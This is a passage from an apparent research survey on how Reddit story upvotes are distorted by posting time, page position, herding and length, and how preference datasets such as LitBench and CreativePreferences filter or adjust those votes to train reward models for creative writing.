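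In a follow-up, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed the vote counts to some workers. To work out how many votes a story would have received without them, they used a simple model. The chance that a worker votes for story $s$ at position $p$ is

$$\rho(s,p) = r_s v_p$$

where $v_p$ is the chance that the worker looks at position $p$, and $r_s$ is the story's appeal, the chance of a vote from someone who has looked at it. In the random orderings each story appeared at many positions, so the researchers could estimate the two factors separately. Only their product affects the votes, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the visibility of the top position to 1. A story with an appeal of 0.1 then gets a vote from 10% of workers at the top of the list. A story with three times the appeal, placed in the middle where visibility is about 0.2, gets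 a vote from only 6%.

Average appeal was three times as high in the top quarter of stories as in the bottom quarter. Visibility differed by a factor of four between the most and least visible quarters of the list. The displayed counts had a smaller effect. Relative to the model's predictions, stories showing the highest counts got about twice as many votes as those showing the lowest. This figure is rough because workers saw a count in the highest range only 165 times.

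Visible counts also changed how people judged what they had read. Among workers who opened a full article, the share who then voted for it rose from 50% without counts to 66% with them. Hogg and Lerman also found a rise when they compared votes on the same article with and without counts, which suggests that workers were not simply opening better articles. Workers who saw counts spent about 20% less time on the task, and those who opened any articles opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 without counts.

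Even so, showing the counts did not measurably weaken the link between votes and appeal. With the most recently recommended stories at the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. With a fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the order mattered much more than showing the counts. The workers earned 12 cents to skim a hundred science headlines, and the website asked them to pick more if they tried to leave early, so the exact numbers won't carry over to people reading fiction for pleasure. The larger effect of position seems more likely to hold, which suggests that anyone correcting story votes should start there.

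### Votes without reading

Voters may not have read what they are voting on. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 Reddit users who agreed to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site from August 2015 to July 2016. The participants voted on 41,540 posts, 30,421 of them (73%) without first opening the content or the comments.

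About 31% of the participants who voted looked at the post first for fewer than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so for at least four-fifths. Participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. This fits the experiments on position, but nobody shuffled the posts here, so the top ones may have been more interesting.

The participants were volunteers, and the extension recorded clicks, so it didn't capture what they read or saw on the page without clicking. More importantly for stories, the 73% figure applies only to posts. The same people cast more than four times as many votes on comments, for which the study has no comparable figure.

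A typical post on Reddit's front page is a headline with a voting arrow beside it, and the article is on another site, so users can vote with one click instead of first spending several minutes reading. Users can also vote from the list on r/WritingPrompts, but the title there usually contains the whole prompt, so they have read all of it when they vote. Those votes affect how many readers the thread gets, but they don't directly favour one story in it over another.

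A reader normally has to open the thread to vote on a story, and the text appears there above the arrow. So the 73% almost certainly overstates how often people vote on stories without reading any of the text. But readers can vote after two paragraphs, or because they recognise the author's name. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a story people read before voting.

In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, the appeal of an article's title and summary had a correlation of 0.42 with the share of workers who voted for it after opening the full text. If story readers often vote based on the opening, the labels will contain more information about openings than about endings. Researchers could easily test this by training one reward model on whole stories and another on only the first hundred words of each. If both predict votes about equally well, the votes contain little usable information about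 the rest of the story.

### No random votes on stories so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomised votes on fiction. The closest one randomised awards. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) anonymously gave Reddit's Gold award to randomly chosen posts by 905 users over two months. Bauer College of Business' *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021) describes the setting as a novel-writing group on Reddit. The awards made recipients post longer pieces more often, especially if they were new to the community. Their new pieces also resembled their own award-winning work more closely.

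If upvotes have a similar effect, early luck affects which stories people write as well as how those stories score. An author whose comic piece happens to do well will write more comic pieces, and a dataset built from the forum will contain more of them even if its vote counts are corrected.

Herding may be weaker on stories than on songs or news comments. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, suggests that herding affects ratings less when people can learn about quality from other sources. Films have reviews and trailers. A new story by an unknown author has neither, but it is short and free, so readers can judge it for themselves by reading it.

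The experiments on songs and news leave little doubt that early votes and page position can change a final count enough to reverse a close comparison. The size of the effect for stories is unknown. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing the same stories to several groups of readers, in random order and with the scores hidden, and counting how often their votes reverse the order in the original thread.

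## Correcting vote counts for time, position and length

Researchers can't rerun an old Reddit thread with the stories in a different order, so they have to work with the existing votes. Most corrections discard the stories or pairs for which something other than quality probably determined the votes. Others keep the data and adjust the scores. Either way, it helps to know how large the distortion is.

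### How large the head start is

The best figure for the advantage of answering earlier comes from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for mathematics and one of the sources of CreativePreferences. Spangher and colleagues compared 411,604 pairs in which both answers responded to the same question. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs, while the longer answer did in only 52.9%. In log-odds, the earlier answer's advantage is ln(0.673/0.327) = 0.72, which is on the same scale as a difference between two Bradley–Terry scores.

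This figure comes from a question site and may not apply to fiction, because a second correct proof adds little to the first, while two stories for one prompt can both be worth reading. People who answer first may also know the subject better, in which case part of the 67.3% reflects the quality of their answers.

Nobody appears to have published the same count for r/WritingPrompts. In the closest result, timing alone (the date and hour of posting and the story's place in the thread's order) predicts which stories scored high with an AUC of 0.829. Spangher and colleagues' text-trained model, which takes at most 1,024 tokens and so excludes the end of longer stories, reaches 0.792. The timing figure reflects changes in the forum's readership as well as the advantage of posting early, because it compares stories across prompts and years.

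LitBench's pair counts allow a rough guess at how often the earlier story wins. The paper reports about 395,000 training pairs that meet the minimum score and vote gap in either posting order. The final set has 43,827 pairs, all won by the later story. Balancing the lengths removed roughly 30% of pairs, so about 63,000, or 16% of the 395,000, must have passed the rule on posting order. That would mean the earlier story won about five pairs in six. The true share is lower because the limits on story length also removed some pairs, but those limits would have had to remove half of all pairs to bring it down to the Math Stack Exchange figure. An undocumented processing step could also explain the difference.

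Early comments get more votes partly because they have longer to collect them. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental-health support threads on Reddit, compared real votes with a simulation in which voters arrive at a steady rate and each votes at random for one of the comments already posted. Suppose such a simulated thread gets one vote an hour for 12 hours, with comments posted at hours 0, 4 and 8. The first comment gets all of the first four votes, half of the next four and a third of the last four, for an expected total of 7.3. The others get 3.3 and 1.3. In the real threads, the first 30% of comments got even more votes than the simulation predicted, although the very earliest were of lower quality. Something besides time was helping them, and the experiments on page position suggest that position was probably part of it.

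Content can still matter a great deal despite a head start of this size. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) predicted comment rankings on Reddit, using as its baseline a model based only on how promptly each comment appeared. Promptness alone didn't guarantee a high score, while a comment's relevance and its sentiment each predicted the score well.

### Pairing, waiting and vote gaps

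The simplest correction is to pair stories from the same prompt, which cancels out whatever they share, including topic, popularity and date. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used the same principle in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* to study which comments Reddit's AI search tool quotes. Pairing also protects against changes to the site. Reddit entirely changed how it computes post scores while *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) was on its way to publication, so a score of 50 may mean different things in different years. But pairing doesn't correct for the order in which the stories appeared.

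A stricter version also requires the texts to be close in time. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) ranked sets of ten consecutive comments posted within a short window in one thread. This shrinks the head start of earlier comments without favouring either posting order. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* found that even a one-hour window is probably too long for some parts of Reddit. With an average of 2.8 stories per prompt, few story threads would contain ten stories, but researchers could keep pairs posted within a few minutes of each other. The resulting dataset would probably be weighted towards stories that people can write quickly.

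Dropping recent stories removes those still collecting votes, but it doesn't correct for how soon after the prompt a story was posted. Chen and colleagues left out the last few months of r/WritingPrompts for StoryER, and Spangher and colleagues left out posts less than three days old from a task on news links. Both assume that votes have mostly stopped arriving by then, which seems safe because most of the Reddit posts in *Talking to the crowd* had received all their comments within 48 hours. But if two stories from last year were posted one hour and twelve hours after the prompt, they are now practically the same age, even though only the first was there when most of the readers visited.

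Minimum scores and vote gaps are meant to filter out differences caused by chance, but how well they work depends on the number of votes. If 24 people each chose between two stories by tossing a coin, a split of 14 to 10 or wider would come up 54% of the time. With 240 people, a split of 140 to 100 or wider would come up about 1% of the time. LitBench's 25% rule accepts both splits, so it is a strict test for popular stories but a very weak one for stories near the minimum score.

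Requiring a minimum vote gap can also increase the advantage of posting early. Among the Math Stack Exchange pairs whose scores differed by at least 5, the earlier answer won 76.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% overall. This makes sense if exposure multiplies votes, because a story with twice as many readers will tend to get many more votes than an equally good rival. Requiring a wide gap therefore removes random errors but leaves labels that depend more on posting order. A developer who uses this filter also needs to correct for time.

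### Keeping only pairs that the later story won

LitBench corrects for posting time by keeping a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. That story had less time to collect votes, so its lead can't be the result of being posted first.

An invented example shows how much this helps. Let the head start be 0.72, so that the earlier of two equally good stories wins 67% of the time. Let $q$ be the true quality of the earlier story minus that of the later one, and suppose it is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then

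$$P(\text{earlier story wins}) = \sigma(0.72 + q)$$

When the earlier story is better, it wins with probability $\sigma(1.72) \approx 0.848$. When the later story is better, it wins with probability $1 - \sigma(-0.28) \approx 0.570$. The better story therefore wins in 70.9% of all pairs, the average of the two.

Now discard every pair that the earlier story won. The later story wins 15.2% of the pairs in which it is worse and 57.0% of those in which it is better, or 36.1% overall. Among these pairs, the label is correct with probability

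$$\frac{0.570}{0.570 + 0.152} \approx 0.789$$

So the rule raises the share of correct labels from 71% to 79% but discards 64% of the pairs. The table shows the same calculation with no head start, and with a head start as large as the one in the Math Stack Exchange pairs that have a wide vote gap.

| Head start | Win rate of the earlier of two equal stories | Correct labels, all pairs | Correct labels, later-wins pairs | Pairs discarded |
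|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 67% | 71% | 79% | 64% |
| 1.17 | 76% | 68% | 82% | 72% |

With no head start, the rule discards half the data with no benefit. Even at 0.72, cleaner labels alone wouldn't justify the loss. As a rule of thumb, if errors are random, the information in a set of yes-or-no labels is proportional to the number of labels times $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share that are correct. By that measure, the smaller set contains about 30% less information than the full one. The case for the rule has to be that these errors aren't random. Errors from a head start all favour the kind of story that is posted early, so collecting more data won't average them out.

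The surviving pairs are also one-sided, because the chosen story is always the one posted later. A program that used only posting times to pick the later story would score 100% on LitBench.

Reward models aren't given posting times, but the text can indicate which story came later. Suppose a stylistic habit is unrelated to quality, but when only one story in a pair has it, that story is the later one 60% of the time. In the example's full set, where later stories win 36% of pairs, the story with the habit wins 47% of the time, a slight penalty. In the later-wins set, it wins 60% of the time. The rule has therefore replaced a small bias against stories that read like later ones with a larger bias in their favour.

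A developer could avoid this by keeping all the pairs that the later story won and an equally large random sample of those that the earlier story won. Posting order would then not predict the label. In the example, about 73% of the labels would be correct, the same as with no head start, and the developer would discard only 28% of the pairs. Spangher and colleagues did something similar on Math Stack Exchange, matching high-scoring and low-scoring answers by their place in the order of answers. Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs in this way for length but not for posting order.

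### Balancing length

Before that balancing, 65.25% of the winning stories in LitBench were longer than their rivals. Voters may like long stories, but the figure may also partly reflect writing time, because long stories take longer to write and every winner in those pairs was posted later than its rival.

Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than their rivals and 160 were about 200 words shorter, they would remove 140 of the pairs with longer winners. Afterwards, the longer story in a pair was as likely to lose as to win.

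For CreativePreferences, Spangher and colleagues divided the r/WritingPrompts stories into seven length ranges and took equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring stories from each. This reduced the average length ratio of high-scoring to low-scoring stories from 1.30 to 1.004.

Both methods balance length over the whole dataset, so length can still predict votes within a subset. If readers prefer short answers to comic prompts and long answers to serious ones, the two effects could cancel across the dataset, but a model that reads the prompt could still learn to predict votes from length.

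One objection to balancing for length is that length can be part of quality. A longer story has more room to develop a character or prepare an ending, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a longer story can be a better one. A model trained on balanced data can still learn that a well-developed story beats a thin one of the same length. But balancing removes the credit for length itself, and probably some of the credit for whatever usually comes with length. The model therefore predicts which story readers choose when length doesn't help predict their choice.

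Correcting for length may remove part of what readers like about long stories. That is a loss when the goal is to describe readers' preferences, but it's probably worthwhile when training a language model to write, because the model can add words much more easily than it can add character development. A reward model that favours length would encourage it to add words to every story. Votes can't be used to determine how much of the advantage of long stories is due to quality. An experiment that gave readers long and short stories at random, and recorded who finished them, could provide a much better estimate.

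### How LitBench tested its filters

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a small Llama model (1 billion parameters) on less carefully filtered data. Accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at 65% with about 395,000 pairs that met the minimum score and vote gap but were not filtered by time or length. It levelled off at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that followed the later-wins rule but had unbalanced lengths, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The 43,827 fully filtered pairs gave better results than either set, although the other sets were 9 and 23 times as large. Even the small models trained on the fully filtered pairs beat the best general-purpose judge.

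Careful selection seems to have helped much more than volume, though the measured advantage is partly due to the test pairs having gone through the same filters as the best training set. The later story won in every test pair. A model trained on ordinary votes may learn a slight preference for early-looking stories, which would count against it on every pair, while training on pairs where the later story won may teach the opposite preference and raise the model's score.

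The test is also balanced for length, with the longer story winning in half of the pairs, so a model that always chose the longer story would score 50%. A model that chose it in 90% of pairs could score at most 60%. Some of the gain from balancing the training data therefore comes from removing a length preference that lowers scores on this test by design. This helps anyone who wants a model without a length bias, but it isn't evidence that the model is better at recognising good writing.

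The two larger training sets also differ in more than the time rule. The set with 1.03 million pairs has that rule but no minimum of 10 upvotes, so it is still the larger of the two. The rise from 65% to 70% therefore combines the effect of the time rule with the effects of more data and lower-scoring stories. A fairer test would compare all three models on labels that don't depend on any of the filters, such as the choices of readers who saw both stories in random order with the scores hidden.

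### Matching on the predicted chance of a high score

When there are too many confounds to balance one at a time, researchers can use propensity matching to combine them into a single number. They train a model to predict each text's chance of a high score from the confounds alone. They then sort the texts into bands by that chance and keep equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring texts in each band. If a post from a busy hour by a prolific author had an 80% chance of a high score, they compare it only with posts that had about the same chance.

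Spangher and colleagues used this method on links to news stories. Their confounds were the hour, the weekday, the age of the post, the site it linked to, the number of posts by the author and the section of Reddit. These predicted the label with an AUC of 0.844 before matching and 0.508 after, which is close to guessing. The matched set contained 49,112 posts.

On Math Stack Exchange, the confound was the question itself, since some questions attract high-scoring answers whatever the answers are like. Sorting the questions into 100 topics and balancing those hardly helped. A model that saw only the question still predicted the answer's label with an AUC of 0.640, down from 0.665. Propensity matching on the words of the question worked much better:

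| What a simple word-count model reads | AUC before matching | AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.650 | 0.469 |
| The answer only | 0.658 | 0.621 |

Before matching, the answer-only model did barely better than the question-only model, so most of its apparent ability to judge answers could have come from differences between questions. After matching, it led by 0.152, partly because the question-only model fell slightly below chance. The same risk exists for any dataset that compares stories across prompts, as the r/WritingPrompts part of CreativePreferences does.

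Matching only works for confounds that someone has recorded, so it can't correct for authors' reputations in the r/WritingPrompts data. Matching also depends on the model that makes the predictions. Spangher and colleagues used a simple model on Math Stack Exchange, and they warn that a stronger one might still find a predictive signal in the questions.

Matching can also discard too much data. In an early version of their task of predicting which Royal Road serials are later sold elsewhere, Spangher and colleagues matched serials on ratings, views, followers and length. Matching lowered the AUC of the confounds from 0.809 to 0.524 but left only 198 serials, and they gave up the matched set as too small. The follower counts also dated from after the deals. A deal can bring in followers, so matching on them may remove part of the outcome the researchers want to predict.

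For story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, Spangher and colleagues balanced only length. They list the effect of posting time on exposure among the task's remaining weaknesses. Timing alone predicts those labels better than their text-trained model does, so this task would be a natural place to apply the method next.

### Subtracting what the confounds predict

Residualisation starts in the same way, with a model that predicts the score from confounds. Instead of discarding texts, researchers subtract the prediction from the actual score and keep the remainder:

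$$\text{corrected score} = \text{actual score} - \text{score predicted from confounds}$$

A story that gets 100 votes when 80 were expected from its posting time and thread has a corrected score of +20. A story that gets 30 votes when 10 were expected has the same score, even though it got three times its expected count and the first story got only 1.25 times. Researchers therefore usually take logarithms of the counts before subtracting, which gives the second story a much higher score.

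Spangher and colleagues corrected the number of "thanks" that users give to solutions on Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics forum. They predicted the logarithm of the count from the solution's place in the thread, its age, the number of views and the number of competing solutions. These four factors, which can be measured without reading the solution, explained 52% of the variation. The correction reduced the correlation between thanks and a solution's age from 0.576 to 0.012. Within a single problem, the correlation with posting order went from −0.550 to +0.061, a slight overcorrection in favour of late solutions.

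The method keeps every text, which matters when a thread has only two or three stories. But when quality is correlated with a confound, the method subtracts some of the effect of quality too. If practised writers finish sooner and post earlier, it attributes votes earned by their skill to posting time and removes them. Page position is even harder to correct for, because it depends partly on the votes a good story has received. Goyal and colleagues discuss this problem in their analysis of Reddit comments and report results with and without controls for visibility.

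Researchers can also leave the votes unchanged and subtract the effects of confounds from a trained model's predictions. Spangher and colleagues adjusted their story model for 70 features this way, which lowered its AUC by about 0.05. As a check, they repeated the subtraction with the features shuffled among the stories, so that the features carried no real information. The AUC still fell by 0.008, so about 15% of the original drop came from noise in the procedure.

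It is debatable whether all 70 features should have been removed. The three that predicted votes best were choppy paragraphs with repeated line breaks, the density of blank lines and short paragraphs, and the number of dialogue punctuation marks, all of which writers choose. If readers enjoy dialogue, subtracting its effect removes a real preference, and the remaining score understates what the model learned about taste. Spangher and colleagues accept this and treat the adjusted figure as a lower bound. They also say that no statistic can decide which features are spurious, and that someone has to make and defend that judgment.

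Timing is a much more plausible confound, and it makes a larger difference. After controlling for the other features, the text-trained model was 0.097 ahead of the criteria-based one. Adding timing to the controls cut that lead to 0.037, a drop of about 62%. The text-trained model's predictions therefore overlap a good deal with timing, even though the model isn't given posting times. When Spangher and colleagues instead compared stories with similar places in the posting order, the lead shrank by only about 30%. That comparison controls for less, since it ignores the hour and the year, but controlling for all the timing features may also remove some differences in quality. Timing probably accounts for between 30% and 62% of the lead.

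### Weighting votes by exposure

Search engine developers have a similar problem when they try to learn from clicks, because the top result gets clicks partly for being at the top. One solution from learning-to-rank research is to give more weight to clicks on results that fewer people saw. If only a quarter of users look at a position, each click there counts as four.

Hogg and Lerman fitted a model to votes on science stories that multiplies a story's appeal $r_s$ by the visibility $v_p$ of its position. The model predicts $N r_s v_p$ votes from $N$ readers. Dividing by $v_p$ removes the effect of position and leaves $N r_s$, which depends only on appeal. Suppose one story has 40 votes at the top of the page, where visibility is 1, and another has 15 votes at a position where visibility is 0.25. The corrected counts are 40 and 60, so the second story becomes the preferred one.

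It would change back if the visibility were really 0.5, because the second story would then have a corrected count of only 30. The correction therefore depends on good estimates of visibility. Hogg and Lerman got theirs from their random orderings, by finding the appeals and visibilities that made the observed votes most likely. To keep this manageable, they assumed that all readers have the same tastes and that looking at one item doesn't affect the chance of looking at another. The second assumption isn't strictly true, since people who acted on one story were more likely to act on its neighbours. The model still predicted the results of new experiments correctly, so the simplification had little effect on the averages.

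Low visibility makes the corrected counts very noisy. At a visibility of 0.05, each vote counts as 20, and one careless click can decide a comparison. Researchers can cap the weights, but this leaves some of the position bias. The correction also doesn't remove herding.

None of the story datasets uses exposure weighting. A story moves up and down the page as votes arrive, and a downloaded thread doesn't record those moves. To apply it, researchers would have to save the order of live threads every few minutes and measure how far down r/WritingPrompts readers usually scroll. Hogg and Lerman's curve wouldn't work as a substitute, because their list had a hundred short summaries and a typical story thread has two or three full stories.

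## What story upvotes reward: length, humour, twists and fit to the prompt

Time and page position account for only part of a story's vote count, and some of the rest must come from the story itself. Length is the easiest property to check. In the StoryER data of Chen and colleagues, high-scoring stories average 487 words and low-scoring ones 452, a difference of about 8%. All of these stories have between 200 and 800 words, which limits the possible difference. Spangher and colleagues set no upper limit, and their high-scoring stories were 30% longer than their low-scoring ones before they balanced the two groups. The low-scoring group probably still included moderators' removal notices at that stage, which may have lowered its average length.

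Long stories get more upvotes even though they tend to be posted later, so readers may like length more than the raw averages suggest. But writers who spend longer on a story may also write better ones.

### Twists and jokes in 50 pairs

Fein and colleagues read and annotated 50 pairs from LitBench to see what the winners had in common. Many winning stories had a twist or surprising humour, often a punchline or wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Another is a dark comedy about a woman and her powerful captor, Decimator. The losing stories often felt dry, and some were hard to finish because the narrative was confusing or the wording strange. One science-fiction story had too many characters for its length and kept changing its point of view. A few losing stories had grammatical mistakes, but grammar rarely seemed to decide the result.

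Reading fifty pairs can suggest which features to look for, but it can't establish how much they matter. Fein and colleagues don't report how many winners had a twist. Even if 30 of the 50 did, the share in the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, and the number would mean little without the same count for the losers. The researchers who built the dataset also did the reading, and they seem to have known which stories had won, which would have made it easy to find reasons for the results.

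LitBench's selection rules also affect the pattern. Every story in it has at least 10 upvotes, so most stories with serious grammatical problems were probably already excluded. Grammar may still matter a good deal in separating stories that get no votes from those that get a few. Every winner in LitBench was also posted after the story it beat, so quick jokes can't have won these pairs by being posted first. This makes the preference for humour more believable. But a punchline may be especially useful in a story posted late, which has to catch the attention of readers scrolling down the page.

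Fein and colleagues compared the explanations that untrained language models wrote for their verdicts with the accuracy of those verdicts. Accuracy was 14.8% higher when the explanation discussed plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. Voters may care about plot, but pairs with an obvious difference in plot may also be easier to judge.

### What readers bring up in comments

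Chen and colleagues used readers' comments to decide what to measure. They ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, on the comments under r/WritingPrompts stories, and named each of the ten resulting groups after an aspect of a story. Crowd-workers then wrote 9,112 reviews of 5,964 stories. In each review, they rated the three to five aspects they felt most confident about from 1 to 5.

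The table shows how often the workers chose each aspect and how they rated it. The last column gives the average rating that a program inferred from Reddit comments, calculated here from the published averages with and without those comments.

| Aspect | Share of workers' reviews that rated it | Workers' average | Average from Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 62% | 2.13 | 3.50 |
| Characters | 56% | 2.21 | 3.35 |
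| Scene description | 46% | 2.18 | 3.26 |
| Middle, twists and conflict | 44% | 2.24 | 3.85 |
| Opening | 40% | 2.53 | 4.27 |
| Novelty | 31% | 2.49 | 4.33 |
| Humour | 13% | 3.25 | 4.37 |
| Horror | 9% | 2.49 | 4.39 |
| Sadness | 5% | 3.12 | 4.24 |
| Heartwarming effect | 5% | 2.99 | 4.80 |

The workers gave humour the highest average rating and endings the lowest. But they chose which aspects to rate, and they probably rated humour mostly when a story had made them laugh, while every story has an ending to rate, good or bad. The Reddit comments were most positive about emotional effects and less positive about scenes, characters and endings. Some of this difference comes from the words themselves, since a reader who calls a story heartwarming is nearly always praising it.

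Seven of the ten aspects have almost exactly 2,000 Reddit comments each, which suggests that Chen and colleagues stopped collecting at that point. The counts therefore don't show which aspects readers mention most.

These averages don't show whether any aspect is related to votes. However, the StoryER model predicted votes slightly better when it also learned from the ratings and comments, so the ten aspects are related to votes. The improvement can't be divided among them, so humour could account for most of it or hardly any.

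### Predicting votes from stated criteria

Spangher and colleagues tried to find out how much of the vote people could explain in words. Their criteria-based model learns to make predictions from a list of scores, one for each criterion, without seeing the story itself. Some of the criteria came from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models proposed others over seven rounds by looking at stories that had been misjudged using the existing criteria and suggesting what was missing.

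Programs calculate some of the scores. For the rest, a language model, Gemma 4 31B, scores the story against a description of one criterion. It gives 1 if the story clearly meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, 0 if it fails, and "NA" if the story gives no evidence either way. Three of the criteria scored this way contributed most to predicting upvotes: deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that someone could read aloud without stumbling, and small tensions that make the reader want to go on.

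The most useful program was supposed to check the shape of the plot. Its published code bases 40% of the score on length, 30% on the number of paragraphs and 30% on the change in verb density. Since the researchers had balanced the data for length, the paragraph count probably accounts for much of its usefulness. The program thus treats paragraph breaks as evidence of plot, even though the study puts short paragraphs and blank lines near the top of its list of spurious features to remove for this forum.

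The model reached an AUC of 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144, by which point adding more made almost no difference. The text-trained model, which learned from the stories and their labels, reached 0.79. By this measure, the 144 criteria capture 57% of the text-trained model's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

The criteria-based model lost even though its judge, Gemma, read more of the long stories than the text-trained model did. Gemma read the first 3,600 characters and the last 2,400, while the text-trained model read only about the first 4,000. If a long story had a twist at the end, only Gemma would have read the twist.

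### What the criteria miss

For each task in the study, two annotators examined 50 texts that the text-trained model had scored highly and the criteria-based model had not. One was a horror story from July 2023, whose monsters are "tall, pale, ghostly things with these dark smiles". The annotators compared the 50 texts with others that the two models had scored more similarly.

In 62% of cases they found something distinctive in the text itself. About half of those texts were clearly written, and 44% had a twist, such as a surprise at the end or a turn towards a bigger picture. In 22% of cases the text stood out only in comparison with others, usually because its idea or style was new. The twists fit what Fein and colleagues noticed in LitBench. But the percentages combine stories with news articles, academic papers and other kinds of text, so we can't tell from them how common twists were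 among the stories.

Novelty is hard to judge from a single story. Gemma scores one story at a time and can't detect whether an idea is already common on the forum, whereas the text-trained model was trained on nearly 77,000 of the forum's stories. To test whether this matters, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based model a crude memory of the forum, made from the labels of the most similar training stories. Its AUC rose from 0.658 to 0.675, which closed 12% of the gap in that experiment. They measured similarity by shared words, so a better measure might close more of it.

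The two models also ranked 7,236 machine-written stories differently. The criteria-based model generally favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the text-trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the text-trained model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. The rankings show what each model learned, but they can't show which model was right because readers didn't vote on these stories.

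### Unspoken taste or hidden confounds

The gap between the models has two plausible explanations. Readers may share tastes that are hard to put into words, which a model can learn from examples but not from a list of criteria. Or the text-trained model may have learned to recognise signs of exposure, fame or something else that affects votes without making a story better.

Spangher and colleagues first checked whether their list of criteria was too short. They estimated, from the rate at which new criteria were still appearing, that the undiscovered ones could add at most about 0.009 to the AUC. This was too low, since adding criteria found by three other published methods raised the AUC by 0.038, to 0.703. They raised their estimate of the ceiling to 0.712, which still leaves a gap of 0.08.

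A better judge would probably help a little. The researchers had five language models score the same 45 criteria, and AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest to 0.660 with Gemma. Rewriting the instructions to suit Gemma added about 0.01 in a separate test with 24 criteria. None of the five was among the strongest models available, so a leading model might do better. But to close the whole gap, it would have to improve on Gemma by much more than Gemma improved on the weakest judge.

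They also considered whether readers of different genres want different things, which a single set of weights would miss. Separate criteria-based models for nine genre tags did no better. Adding the spurious features to the criteria-based model's inputs raised its AUC only from about 0.67 to 0.69.

These checks make it unlikely that a poor list of criteria explains the whole gap, but they do less to rule out unmeasured confounds. Controlling for known spurious features lowers the text-trained model's AUC towards 0.73, and also controlling for posting time, as the previous section described, removes more than half of its remaining lead.

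Author identity could also matter, but Spangher and colleagues couldn't audit it. One author's stories for different prompts can appear in both the training and test sets, so a model could learn to recognise a popular author's style and score it highly. In a different task, predicting which posts moderators had removed from nine other subreddits, the text-trained model did about as well on new authors as on ones it had seen. This is only mildly reassuring, because an author's fame probably matters less to a moderator applying rules than to a reader casting a vote.

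Spangher and colleagues found larger gaps in fields where more people took part in the judgment, and no gap for curated best-of lists of fiction. They see this as a sign of collective taste, meaning knowledge that a community holds without writing it down. Confounds could produce the same pattern, because page position and herding affect a crowd's votes much more than an editor's choice.

Taste probably explains some of the gap, but less than the difference between 0.665 and 0.79 suggests. A more cautious comparison uses the larger set of criteria, at 0.703, and the text-trained model after adjustment for spurious features, at 0.737. Stated criteria then capture 86% of the text-trained model's advantage over guessing, up from 57%. This comparison may understate the text-trained model's performance, because its adjusted AUC is a lower bound, but it also leaves out posting time, and accounting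 for that would narrow the gap further.

### Popular prompts and stories that fit them

A story's votes can depend on both the popularity of its prompt and how well the story fits that prompt, but only fit has to do with the writing. Popularity affects every story under a prompt, while fit varies from story to story, since one writer may use the premise cleverly and another may barely touch it.

Spangher and colleagues estimated how much the prompt matters from the prompts that have several stories in their data. They measured uncertainty as entropy, written $H$, which is zero when the label is certain and highest when it is a coin toss. If $y$ is the label, the share of uncertainty that the prompt removes is

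$$\frac{H(y) - H(y \mid \text{prompt})}{H(y)}$$

They put this share at 48%, which is probably much too high if they didn't correct for labels that match by chance. If a coin toss decided each label, the formula would still give 50% with two stories per prompt and 31% with three.

These prompts have 2.6 stories each on average, so chance alone would produce about 36%. A rough correction for chance puts the real share nearer 15% than 48%.

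The share of stories that reach a score of 10 ranges from 7% to 57%, depending on the prompt's genre tag. Adding the tag to the criteria-based model raised its AUC from 0.668 to 0.684 over all stories, but only from 0.653 to 0.656 among stories with the same tag. The tag helped the model predict which groups of stories would do well, but did little to help it pick the better story within a group.

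The text-trained model has learned more than which prompts are popular. Spangher and colleagues took prompts with both a high-scoring and a low-scoring story and had each model choose between the stories. The text-trained model chose a high-scoring story about 6 percentage points more often than the criteria-based model did (margin of error roughly 5 points). When the two models disagreed, the text-trained model was right 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based one. The compared stories share a prompt, so the prompt's popularity can't explain this result, but differences in posting time still could.

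There is much less evidence about fit to the prompt. It isn't one of the ten aspects that Chen and colleagues drew from readers' comments, one of the reasons Fein and colleagues list for why stories won, or one of the three strongest criteria in CreativePreferences. One way to measure how much fit matters would be to give a trained model each story with the wrong prompt. If the model still ranked the stories in a thread equally well, its rankings wouldn't depend on fit.

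Fit may be missing from these lists because nearly every story fits well enough. Each one is a reply to a prompt, and the forum doesn't require writers to follow every detail. Fit may also help make a twist work. Readers see the premise before any of the stories, so they already have some idea of where it might lead. A writer has to engage with the premise to surprise them, so some of the votes for twists may also be votes for an inventive answer to the prompt.

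## How r/nosleep, r/HFY and Royal Road differ in what they reward

An inventive answer to a prompt can do well on r/WritingPrompts, but many story communities have no prompts. Their readers come for a particular kind of story, and the ways they can show approval differ by site, so readers may upvote a story in one community for very different reasons than they follow one in another.

### Horror that readers pretend to believe

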